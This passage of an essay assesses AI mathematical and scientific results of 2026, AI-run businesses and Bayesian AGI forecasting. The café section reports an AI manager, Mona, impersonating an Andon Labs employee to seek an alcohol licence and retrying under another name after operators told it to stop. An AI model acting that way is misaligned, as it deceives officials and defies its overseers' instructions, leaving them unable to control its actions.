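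Masullo's rival proof, which took him twelve years and uses a completely different approach, may give people an explanation sooner. At about 940 pages, his draft is long for a human proof but short enough for specialists to read. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, told the New York Times that it was credible and had no major gaps. Masullo was more cautious and said the paper was not fit for submission. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* notes that his proof has no Lean version. The checks that settled Alpöge's proof within a day therefore can't be run on it.

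### VP and VNP

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables give longer formulas of the same kind. The formula for a 13-by-13 table has more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

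The determinant is easy to compute because its minus signs let terms cancel, so a computer can simplify the table step by step without writing out the full formula. Nobody had found such a shortcut for the permanent, and Valiant conjectured that none exists. He defined VP as the class of formulas that can be calculated with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, and VNP as a class that contains VP and also includes the permanent. His conjecture is that the two classes are different. The better-known question of whether P equals NP is similar but concerns computation in general, and it remains open.

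Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI. Its 70-page paper names an internal research version of Claude as the author. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's Lean proof and that OpenAI also supplied one. But Anthropic's documentation stated that no human mathematician had checked the work. Lean confirms the statements in its files, but a person still has to confirm that those statements match the paper's claims. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had a definition. The two companies also reached the same conclusion by partly different arguments, which gives some further reassurance.

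OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, published the next day, shows why the wording matters. The textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Strassen's method lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to 2.37. OpenAI now claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the paper claims this for calculations with or without division, but OpenAI's Lean proof covers only those without. Readers who saw only that Lean had verified the result could easily think it had verified the whole claim.

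Valiant's conjecture and the matrix result are therefore less settled than the Riemann hypothesis. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called the progress on Valiant's problem unprecedented, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, but he and others said the field would need time to study the proofs.

### What compute bought

OpenAI has disclosed some of what it spent, and Anthropic has given no figure for its two biggest results.

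| Result | Published compute or cost |
|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | One prompt, no cost given |
| Ten results from the summer | About $2,000 in tokens |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 agents for 88 hours, several million dollars |
| Riemann hypothesis | Undisclosed |
| VP and VNP | Undisclosed by either company |

The $2,000 figure is ambiguous. OpenAI referred to the total tokens needed to solve "these problems", which suggests that all ten together cost that much. Willison (2026) took it to mean up to $2,000 for each. He also pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. If it tried a thousand problems and published ten, the cost per result would be far higher.

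The Navier–Stokes work used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by a single agent. If "several million" means five million dollars, each agent cost about $500. ENTER.CO mentions a reported total of $15 million, which would raise that to about $1,500. OpenAI also produced its own proof for the Euler equations, using nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours. The harder problem took about 176 times as many agent-hours, but it may not have needed that many, since OpenAI has not said whether a smaller group would have failed.

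FrontierMath Erdős provides the best evidence about returns to spending, because Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed list of 68 problems shows failures as well as successes. Astra's run solved two of the problems and cost at most $20,400. AI systems solved five across all attempts, which reportedly cost more than $220,000 in total. Spending over ten times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. The attempts weren't a controlled experiment, but the result resembles the diminishing returns to inference compute that ARC Prize found with o3.

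Poor returns are more tolerable in mathematics than in most fields because checking takes so little time and computing power. One of the independent checkers processed the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads.

These results don't show how much training compute contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic got their biggest results from internal models and have not published how much compute they used to train them. Outsiders can't tell whether the models improved because of larger training runs, more reinforcement learning or better methods. Defending step 2 of the argument with these results requires assuming that more compute was an important cause, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from public information.

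### How people have read the results

Gary Marcus plays down the results. He stresses that an expert guided Claude to the Riemann proof and that the proof depended on Lean. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

He is right that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Claude had failed in August when Anthropic simply asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the unit distance disproof took one prompt, and no comparable guide appears in the accounts of Valiant's conjecture. His point about Lean is weaker. For the ten summer results and for Navier–Stokes, the models found the argument first and formalised it afterwards, so Lean mainly helped to convince people. It may well have played a bigger part in training the models or in the search for the Riemann proof. The comparison with Deep Blue is partly fair. Deep Blue's skill at chess did not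 carry over to anything else, and mathematics, like chess, has exact rules. But mathematics is much broader, and these models have produced results about fluids, prime numbers, geometry and the limits of computation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, sees the same proof as cause for alarm. He thinks the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He also notes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign decades in advance, so nobody can say they chose it after the fact. This answers a doubt about the earlier successes, that AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

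This reply to the doubt about selection is good but incomplete. OpenAI tried its internal model on the remaining Millennium problems in September and announced a solution to only one of them. Most attempts on FrontierMath Erdős failed. His main claim depends heavily on how much time and money a test takes. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but researchers may need years to find out whether a drug works, and a large, expensive run to find out whether a new way of training models works. Even if the methods carry over to those fields, they might produce results there much more slowly.

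Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, has concluded that raw intelligence is no longer the limit. If he is right, the remaining obstacles include data, tools, experiments and the time people take to adopt new systems. The mathematical results can't show this, because most of those obstacles hardly exist in mathematics. Even there, the models failed to solve more than 60 of the 68 Erdős problems, and a lack of ability could explain this as easily as a lack of budget.

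Many mathematicians object for a different reason. They think a proof should explain why something is true. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that Alpöge's proof doesn't do this at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and compared it to strip-mining. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao and connects his criticism with a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who thought mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

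This is a fair criticism of how Alpöge published the proof and, for now, of its value to other mathematicians, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that AI can make discoveries. Tao himself had said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because proving it would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the 17 million lines contain something of that sort that nobody has identified yet. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, told Scientific American that a proof people understood could serve as "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports. The complaint also doesn't apply to every result. Mathematicians learned enough from the unit distance disproof to write five more papers, and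 Verhoeff's second proof is shorter and clearer than the one he had helped to write.

### Which kinds of new capability these results show

AI systems can now produce results that no human had. The unit distance disproof is a clearer example than the Riemann proof, although it is less famous. The model needed very little help, people have studied and used the result, and nobody has come forward with an earlier human solution. Alpöge supplied the direction for the Riemann proof, and Masullo may have had a proof first.

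There is also good evidence that models now succeed at some tasks they used to fail. Verhoeff asked for the same proof twice, six months apart, and got it only the second time. This is only one user and one problem, but he kept the request about the same and the model did the work alone. Claude's change from failing on the Riemann hypothesis in August to succeeding in November is more dramatic, but it is a worse comparison because by November Claude had Alpöge's guidance and OpenAI's October results to build on.

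Developers have trained reasoning models intensively on mathematics since 2024, so the results are not good evidence that the models have skills their training did not target. The results cover an impressive range of mathematics, and some of that range may have surprised the developers too. But only tests on work that looks nothing like a proof could show that the same training produces ability outside mathematics.

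## 2025 to 2026: results outside mathematics

Theoretical physics is the field closest to mathematics, so it is a good place to look for similar results. Much of the work is calculation, and none of it needs a laboratory. But a calculation only shows what follows from a theory, and physicists still need experiments to test whether the theory is correct.

### Calculations in physics

An early success, in February 2026, concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists predict the results of particle collisions by calculating amplitudes, numbers that determine how likely each outcome is. Andrew Strominger of Harvard was stuck on a conjecture about gluon amplitudes. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger and his colleagues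 then spent a week checking the proof by hand and writing it up. One of them, Alex Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger said that people might have found the trick the next day, or never.

Matt von Hippel, who used to work on such calculations, was more reserved in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (4gravitons, 2026). He compared the AI's role to that of a newcomer looking for a project, who turns senior physicists' messy results into a neat general formula. He also complained that the OpenAI paper made it hard to tell how impressed to be.

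Von Hippel later challenged AI companies to solve one of the big outstanding problems in his old field. One example was calculating an amplitude at nine loops in a simplified relative of the theory of gluons. Each extra loop makes a prediction more exact and the calculation much harder. Anthropic took up the challenge, and Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, describes the result in his blog post *Some HEP-TH News*. Anthropic's staff gave Claude a one-sentence prompt and then mostly told it to keep going. Claude finished after using $1,000 to $2,000 of computing, and the physicist Lance Dixon validated the answer with his own techniques.

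This is probably the cleanest AI result in physics so far, because nobody had the answer before, the model needed very little help and an outside expert could check it. It is also modest because, as Woit notes, Claude seems to have used known methods and the number has no practical application.

Models have become very good at solving theoretical physics problems. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of 50 unpublished problems from different areas of the field. The test's designers estimated that a world-class expert would need almost a day for each. Astra solved 49 at an average cost of under $3. The physicists first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. But the problems required only known methods, and the report adds that models are still worse at choosing an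 important question or noticing when to change direction.

A paper from late 2025 shows what can go wrong when a model supplies the idea. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that the main idea of his article in the peer-reviewed journal Physics Letters B had come from GPT-5. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London replied in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that physicists had known the answer to the paper's question for 35 years, and that GPT-5 had pointed in the wrong direction. Another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, wrote in *AI's First Physics Paper* that the idea would have impressed him coming from a graduate student, but he agreed that GPT-5 had gaps in its knowledge of the existing literature. The journal had accepted the paper, so peer review was a much weaker check here than Dixon's calculation was for the nine-loop result.

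### The Standard Model on a lattice

The Standard Model is the theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity. Physicists can do some of its hardest calculations by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, of separate points. This works well for electromagnetism and the strong force. The weak force is much harder because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and for fifty years physicists have not agreed on how to put it on a lattice.

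In 1998 Martin Lüscher solved a simpler version of the problem. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, extended Lüscher's method to cases that include the Standard Model. Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* quotes a statement in which Craig calls Astra "essential to this result". Craig proposed the strategy, which changed over several rounds with Astra and outside experts. Astra led the proof and ran checks in Lean. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never written a paper on lattice theory, so Astra seems to have supplied mathematical expertise that he would otherwise have needed from a collaborator.

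Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice" (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). It is still unknown whether his construction satisfies reflection positivity, a condition that a lattice theory should meet to describe a proper quantum system. It is also unknown what happens as the distance between the grid points shrinks to zero, as it must for the lattice to describe real space.

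OpenAI made a much bigger claim about the same subject on 26 October, when it announced a rigorous proof that certain quantum theories exist mathematically, including the theory of the strong force and "a unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit quotes the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). Von Hippel explains in 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* that physicists were already happy with theories of this type, but mathematicians wanted more.

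OpenAI presented part of the work as a solution to the existence half of another Millennium problem. Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes the kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the supposed completion of the Standard Model has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

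Woit is a harsh critic of hype in physics, but his two objections are specific, and other experts can check them. Neither depends on an error in the proof. As with the matrix multiplication result, a company's announcement can include claims that the Lean proof doesn't establish.

### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

The most ambitious claim appeared on 25 November, two days after the proofs of Valiant's conjecture. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum version of Einstein's theory of gravity. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens.

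Physicists have tried to combine gravity with quantum mechanics for about a century. The standard approach treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed spacetime, and its more precise calculations give infinite answers. Chandrasekaran starts instead from a causal diamond, the region between the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. He solves the classical equations that restrict the gravitational field on the diamond's boundary, then turns the remaining independent quantities into quantum ones. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds by summing over the possible states of the boundaries they share.

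He claims that these sums are finite. His test case is the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual method of expanding in powers of Newton's constant G gives an infinite answer. A simple integral shows how a finite quantity can look infinite when expanded this way:

∫ from 1 to ∞ of dk / (k(1 + Gk)) = ln(1 + 1/G)

For any G above zero, the answer is finite. But expanding in powers of G before integrating makes the first term the integral of 1/k, which is infinite. Chandrasekaran argues that the infinity in his far more complicated calculation has the same kind of cause.

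He also claims that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states, that his theory gives the accepted formula for black hole entropy, and that Einstein's equations reappear at low energies with their first quantum corrections.

Specialists were mostly doubtful. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Oppenheim thinks the paper solves none of the serious problems and does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity. Woit dismissed it as worthless publicity for OpenAI. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained that it makes no testable predictions and overlaps with published ideas. Kajuri pointed out that it contains work that would once have taken years.

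Oppenheim's reaction carries less weight than some others because he defends a rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* mentions, and he relied partly on a list of problems that Claude had found. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises a more precise criticism from another physicist's review. In Einstein's theory, physical laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The reviewer objects that Chandrasekaran assumes his quantum theory keeps this symmetry and doesn't prove that a consistent theory with all the required properties exists. This gap is serious because a symmetry of a classical theory can fail in the quantum version.

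According to Xataka, the paper's author admits that it describes empty space without matter, that one step is only heuristic, and that it offers nothing measurable today. In July, Ciambelli and Klinger had taken a closely related approach in *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (2026), using similar mathematical tools but only for small disturbances.

Any such theory must recover the black hole formula and Einstein's equations, but doing so is weak evidence for this one because the author knew the answers beforehand. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a physicist's essay from a few days earlier, illustrates the broader point with general relativity. The theory explained the drift in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted a new prediction confirmed, which happened in 1919 when astronomers measured the bending of starlight. String theory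 and loop quantum gravity have gone decades without a comparable test.

Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran considers it the scientist's job to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge whether the answers matter. He also said that formal tools can't replace human judgment on whether such a result is legitimate. By that standard, his own paper is an interesting proposal, but other physicists have yet to accept its importance.

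### The enzyme claim

In 2023, Amodei had been especially hopeful about new connections in biology. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then published an article headlined *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

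If the group is right, the case resembles that of José Penadés, whose team had already reached the conclusion that Google's AI co-scientist proposed. Another laboratory can test whether the enzymes behave as Anthropic claims, but that test would not show what Claude contributed. For that, outsiders would need a record of what the Copenhagen group gave Claude and what Claude added.

### Research on AI itself

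AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research, and they can run many of its experiments on a computer. If models can make discoveries in any experimental science, AI research is a likely one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results match the physics test, in which models did well at carrying out a task and worse at deciding what was worth doing.

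Anthropic's own figures are more impressive. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the increase is more informative than the exact share.

In July, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin, examined another of Anthropic's measures. The company took cases in which its researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction and asked what Claude Mythos would have done. The model suggested something better 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, it did so 20% of the time. If researchers thought they had gone wrong in a tenth of all decisions and chosen well in the rest, Claude would have improved on about 24% of them. AI models judged which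 direction was better, although they could see how each project had turned out.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to build better AI, but argues that on present evidence this won't lead to runaway progress. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that each advance takes more resources than the last and that ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI merely to keep up their current pace.

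A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose each unit of progress helps researchers make a further k units. Those lead to k² more, and so on, which gives a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

As long as k is below 1, the total is finite, so the loop speeds up progress by a limited amount. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak would have k between 0.1 and 0.2, making progress only about 11% to 25% faster.

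Naam wrote in September that he saw no sign of acceleration, but in November METR reported a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which it attributed mostly to AI's help. In the simple model, that speed-up would put k at about 0.47, well above the range for Naam's estimate but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. This is evidence that Naam underestimated the loop, but not that an explosion has begun. His doubts about benchmarks also apply to METR's figure.

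Wiblin explained the first signs of faster progress differently. He thought Claude Mythos had jumped ahead because it was a much larger model, and that progress had then returned to its old rate. But he had only two data points, and METR's later study ruled out faster growth in training compute. Noah Smith, the blogger who published Naam's essay, is undecided about the loop and doubts it matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects either way.

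### Running a business

Most jobs don't have a set of correct answers to check work against. Wiblin reviewed several attempts to measure how well AI systems do these jobs. His results date from July 2026, before Astra and the latest Claude models.

Models improved a great deal on short office tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 professions, including estate agents and financial advisers. In September 2025, the best models produced better work than experienced professionals on about 40% of its tasks. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, and human graders might be less generous. The tasks also come with clear instructions, so they cover only the parts of a job that somebody has already defined.

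AA-Briefcase is meant to be closer to a whole job. It gives a model about a month's work in a field such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and people who want conflicting things. Claude Fable 5 did better than any other model, but it fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

Another test, Vending-Bench 2, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. Over a year, the typical result rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The test's designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Part of the gap exists because some newer models refuse to use the ruthless tactics that earn the most, but Wiblin says models also fail to step back and work out how to win.

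The company Andon Labs put AI managers in charge of two real businesses. In Stockholm, a system called Mona runs a café with two human baristas. It obtained electricity and broadband, and on most days it orders the food and coffee on time. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café has no way to cook them, made up a floor plan for a permit application, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. After two months, the café had sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

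A San Francisco shop managed by a version of Claude lost about $30,000 in three months, mostly to rent. Its daily operations were adequate, but Wiblin found almost no long-term strategy.

Two struggling businesses don't prove that AI can't run one, since many new cafés fail under human owners too. The mistakes are more informative than the losses, because a person who could pass a fraction of the tests these models pass would know not to order raw eggs without a stove to cook them on. Wiblin nevertheless sees progress from catastrophic failure to "mere failure", because earlier systems often forgot what they were doing.

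### Driving and robots

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk was celebrating the arrival of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there were still no level-5 autonomous cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. NDTV (2026) quotes him saying that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

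One critic answered that the 17-year-old had in fact had 17 years of training. That is fair, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. A person awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 100,000 hours by age 17, and a billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. Evolution may have given people a useful start, but that would also support LeCun's view that current systems lack something people have.

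Another critic pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. A car can do that within a limited area and still fall short of level 5. The objection shows that AI can drive well, but it doesn't answer LeCun's point about how much data AI needs.

None of this is much evidence against near-term AGI under the survey definition, which covers only non-physical work. It matters more for claims of superintelligence, and for minimal AGI if slow learning from experience affects office jobs as well as driving.

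### Why mathematics is ahead

People have proposed several reasons for the gap between mathematics and other fields. They lead to different expectations for 2027.

| Explanation | What we should see in 2027 if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Checking is cheap in mathematics | Large gains in calculation and code, small ones in strategy and fundamental theory |
| Experiments are slow | Laboratory confirmations of ideas that models proposed in 2026 |
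| Models learn little on the job | Good work in the first week of a job, and the same mistakes months later |
| Skills transfer poorly | Low scores on unfamiliar kinds of work until developers train for them |
| Developers have made little effort so far | Rapid gains in any field that a large company makes a priority |

Much of AI's record in physics fits the idea that AI does better where results are easy to check. The nine-loop answer, for example, gained acceptance more easily than the theory of quantum gravity. Easy checking provides rewards during training and lets people trust the finished result. If hard checking only made results harder to trust, models might already have produced good theories that nobody has had time to confirm. Wiblin emphasises the effect on training, and reports that METR and others consider frequent feedback the best predictor of where AI improves fastest.

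Vending-Bench 2 doesn't fit this explanation well. A computer can score the simulation exactly, and developers can run it as often as they like, yet models earned about a sixth of what its designers expect from a good player. Slow experiments can't explain that result either, although they are probably the main obstacle in much of biology.

The café supports the idea that models learn too little on the job, since Mona kept ordering items as they came to mind and never settled into a routine. But programming agents became useful for long projects in late 2025, and Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning that could explain this. Agents can evidently do some long projects without continual learning, perhaps because a programming project leaves a written record that they can consult.

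Training in mathematics appears to have helped with theoretical physics, which is some evidence of transfer, but the two fields are closely related. The high scores on office tasks may come from training for those tasks rather than from transfer. The 3% on AA-Briefcase suggests that skill at separate tasks doesn't yet carry over well to combining them.

Lack of effort probably explains part of the gap. Companies concentrated on programming because it responds well to training, sells well and speeds up their own research. Von Hippel's challenge shows that a problem can remain unsolved until somebody tries a model on it. But companies also choose fields where they can measure success, so the effect of effort is hard to separate from the effect of easy checking. The clearest evidence would come from a company that tried hard in a field without a quick, reliable score. Even then, as Wiblin points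 out, nobody has a common scale for clean and messy tasks, so it could be hard to tell whether the gap had narrowed.

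## How missing and arriving breakthroughs should change a forecast

Anyone forecasting AGI at the end of 2026 has to weigh several years without important discoveries against the mathematical results that followed. Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far each should move an estimate. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

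### A worked example

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

As an illustration, a forecaster might start with a 40% probability of AGI by 2030, which is odds of about 0.67. The forecaster thinks the chance of reaching the end of 2025 without discoveries was 50% if AGI is coming by 2030, and 90% if it isn't. Multiplying 0.67 by 50/90 gives odds of 0.37, or a probability of about 27%.

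Next, the forecaster considers the mathematical results of 2026, which they think had a 50% chance of happening if AGI is coming by 2030. People disagree about how likely the results were if AGI is not coming by then, so the table gives two versions, both starting from 27%.

| Evidence | Chance if AGI comes by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discoveries by 2025 | 50% | 90% | 27% |
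| The 2026 mathematics, if it is hard to do without general ability | 50% | 15% | 55% |
| The 2026 mathematics, if narrow ability is often enough | 50% | 40% | 32% |

The missing discoveries lower the estimate by 13 points, which is a real change but far from a refutation. To go from 40% to 0.1%, which is still above the forum sceptic's October 2025 estimate, the forecaster would have to think the discoveries were about 670 times as likely to be missing if AGI were not on the way as if it were. The sceptic also had other reasons, which would have had to account for most of their doubt.

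The size of the change also depends on the definition of AGI. Under Shane Legg's minimal definition, which a system could meet without discovering anything, the chance of seeing no discoveries might be 85% if AGI is near and 90% if it isn't. Seeing none would then lower the estimate only from 40% to about 39%.

If missing discoveries count against near-term AGI, actual discoveries must count in its favour. In the example, discoveries by 2025 had a 50% chance if AGI was near and a 10% chance if it wasn't, so they would have raised the estimate to 77%. A critic who used the lack of mathematical results as evidence before 2026 therefore can't call their arrival irrelevant. It is consistent to say that such results never mattered much, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did in January 2026. In an interview that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he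 said that AI was far from true invention no matter how many Erdős problems it solved. He wanted to see a breakthrough conjecture, or a new theory on the level of general relativity.

Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake and count the same evidence several times. If the forecaster multiplied the odds by 50/15 separately for the unit distance conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, the estimate would rise from 27% to 93%. But once AI has solved one of these problems, it is more likely to solve the others whether or not AGI is near, so each later result should move the estimate less.

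### Could mathematics fall without general ability?

The 55% and 32% estimates differ only in the assumed chance of seeing these results if AGI is not near, which is 15% for the first and 40% for the second.

Alexandr Wang of Meta has given a reason to choose a low number. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes, he wrote that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis". He expects a system that can solve the hypothesis to manage AI research soon, and then to improve itself without human help. This assumes that tasks have about the same order of difficulty for AI as for people. Managing a café is also much less demanding than number theory, yet the AI system that tried it in Stockholm ordered eggs it had no way to cook. Wang treats missing context and know-how as practical details, but they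 may be most of the problem.

Wiblin would choose a higher number. In July he called the disproof of the unit distance conjecture ambiguous evidence about AGI, because he expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics anyway. He also thought the model's method was fairly ordinary. It listed the possible approaches, worked through them until one remained, and persisted with that one, using ideas already in the literature. At least one human mathematician had started on the same approach and given up because it was so laborious.

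Wiblin said he would change his mind if an AI had a flash of insight that reorganised a whole problem. Such flashes might be a sign of deeper understanding that would carry over to other research, because developers don't directly reward them. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain in the Riemann proof, which startled Alpöge, could be an example. But only Alpöge has described how it came about, and other mathematicians haven't yet explained what the step does.

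Whether 15% or 40% is more reasonable depends on how much training on checkable tasks improves a model at everything else. Wiblin complained that almost four years after ChatGPT, outsiders still had very little idea, and that if the companies knew, they weren't publishing it. If such training helps a lot, a model that can do this mathematics should be close to doing many other things, and 15% is reasonable. If it helps only a little, 40% may even be too low.

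A forecaster who can't decide between the two can average them. That gives the mathematics a 27.5% chance in a world without AGI by 2030, and the estimate stays at about 40%.

### Counting failures

To use Bayes' rule, a forecaster has to supply the probabilities. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to rely less on personal judgment by counting how long people had failed to build AGI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and since then had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

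Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what it is, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate. If f is the estimated chance on the first trial, then after n failures

chance on the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/f)

Someone who starts by giving success a 50% chance drops to 33% after one failure and to 10% after eight. Someone who starts at 0.33% drops only to 0.27% after 70 failures. A long record of failure should therefore lower mainly the forecasts of people who expected quick success.

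The result also depends on what counts as a trial. One option is a calendar year, with a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year. Another is a tenfold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs. For illustration, assume that compute grew tenfold every six years until 2010 and has since grown 4.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports. The first tenfold increase then takes six years, so keeping the initial optimism the same means giving it a 1 in 50 chance, six times the first year's chance.

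| | Trials are years | Trials are tenfold increases in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on the first trial | 1 in 300 | 1 in 50 |
| Failures by the end of 2026 | 70 | about 19 |
| Further trials by the end of 2030 | 4 | about 3 |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 1.1% | about 4% |

Counting tenfold increases in compute instead of years makes the estimated probability of AGI by 2030 about four times as high, because those increases have been happening much faster than they used to. If compute had always grown at the same rate, the two methods would give almost the same estimate.

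Davidson also considered counting the years of work researchers had put in. His central estimate in 2021 was about an 8% chance that AGI would arrive by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. These figures are much lower than most current forecasts because the person in isolation knows nothing about what AI systems can do. They are best used as a starting point, before looking at GPT-3, benchmarks or the Riemann proof.

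A commenter on the forum version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless because there was no clear "first trial" of AGI and no sensible way to give it a probability. The commenter also doubted that the first trial would have much to do with the success of later ones. The second complaint seems more serious. The formula suits a gambler looking for a winning slot machine, who learns from each loss only that this machine probably pays out rarely. But research builds on earlier work, so a failed attempt can improve the next one's chances.

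We can apply the same formula to discoveries, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. If each year since ChatGPT counts as a trial, three had passed without a major discovery by the end of 2025. A person who had given the first year a 50% chance should have given 2026 a 20% chance, and a person who started at 10% should have given it about 8%. Someone who started at 50% but counted every year since 1956 would have given 2026 only about 1.4%. The record doesn't show which count is right.

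### When compute growth slows

Forecasters who expect AGI soon often warn that the present rate of growth can't last much beyond 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, they say, it will be less likely to arrive in any given year afterwards.

The limit is mostly physical. Wiblin says the world's AI compute has been tripling every year, while the number of machines that make the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have made up part of the difference by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. He expects them to use a huge share of total production by 2030, so this source of growth will run out. Money and the number of people who can do the research are limits too.

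As a rough calculation, suppose the growth of training compute falls from fivefold to 1.6-fold a year. If time horizons have been doubling every four months because of compute, they would then double about every 14 months. A 64-fold increase, which takes two years at the present rate, would take about seven years.

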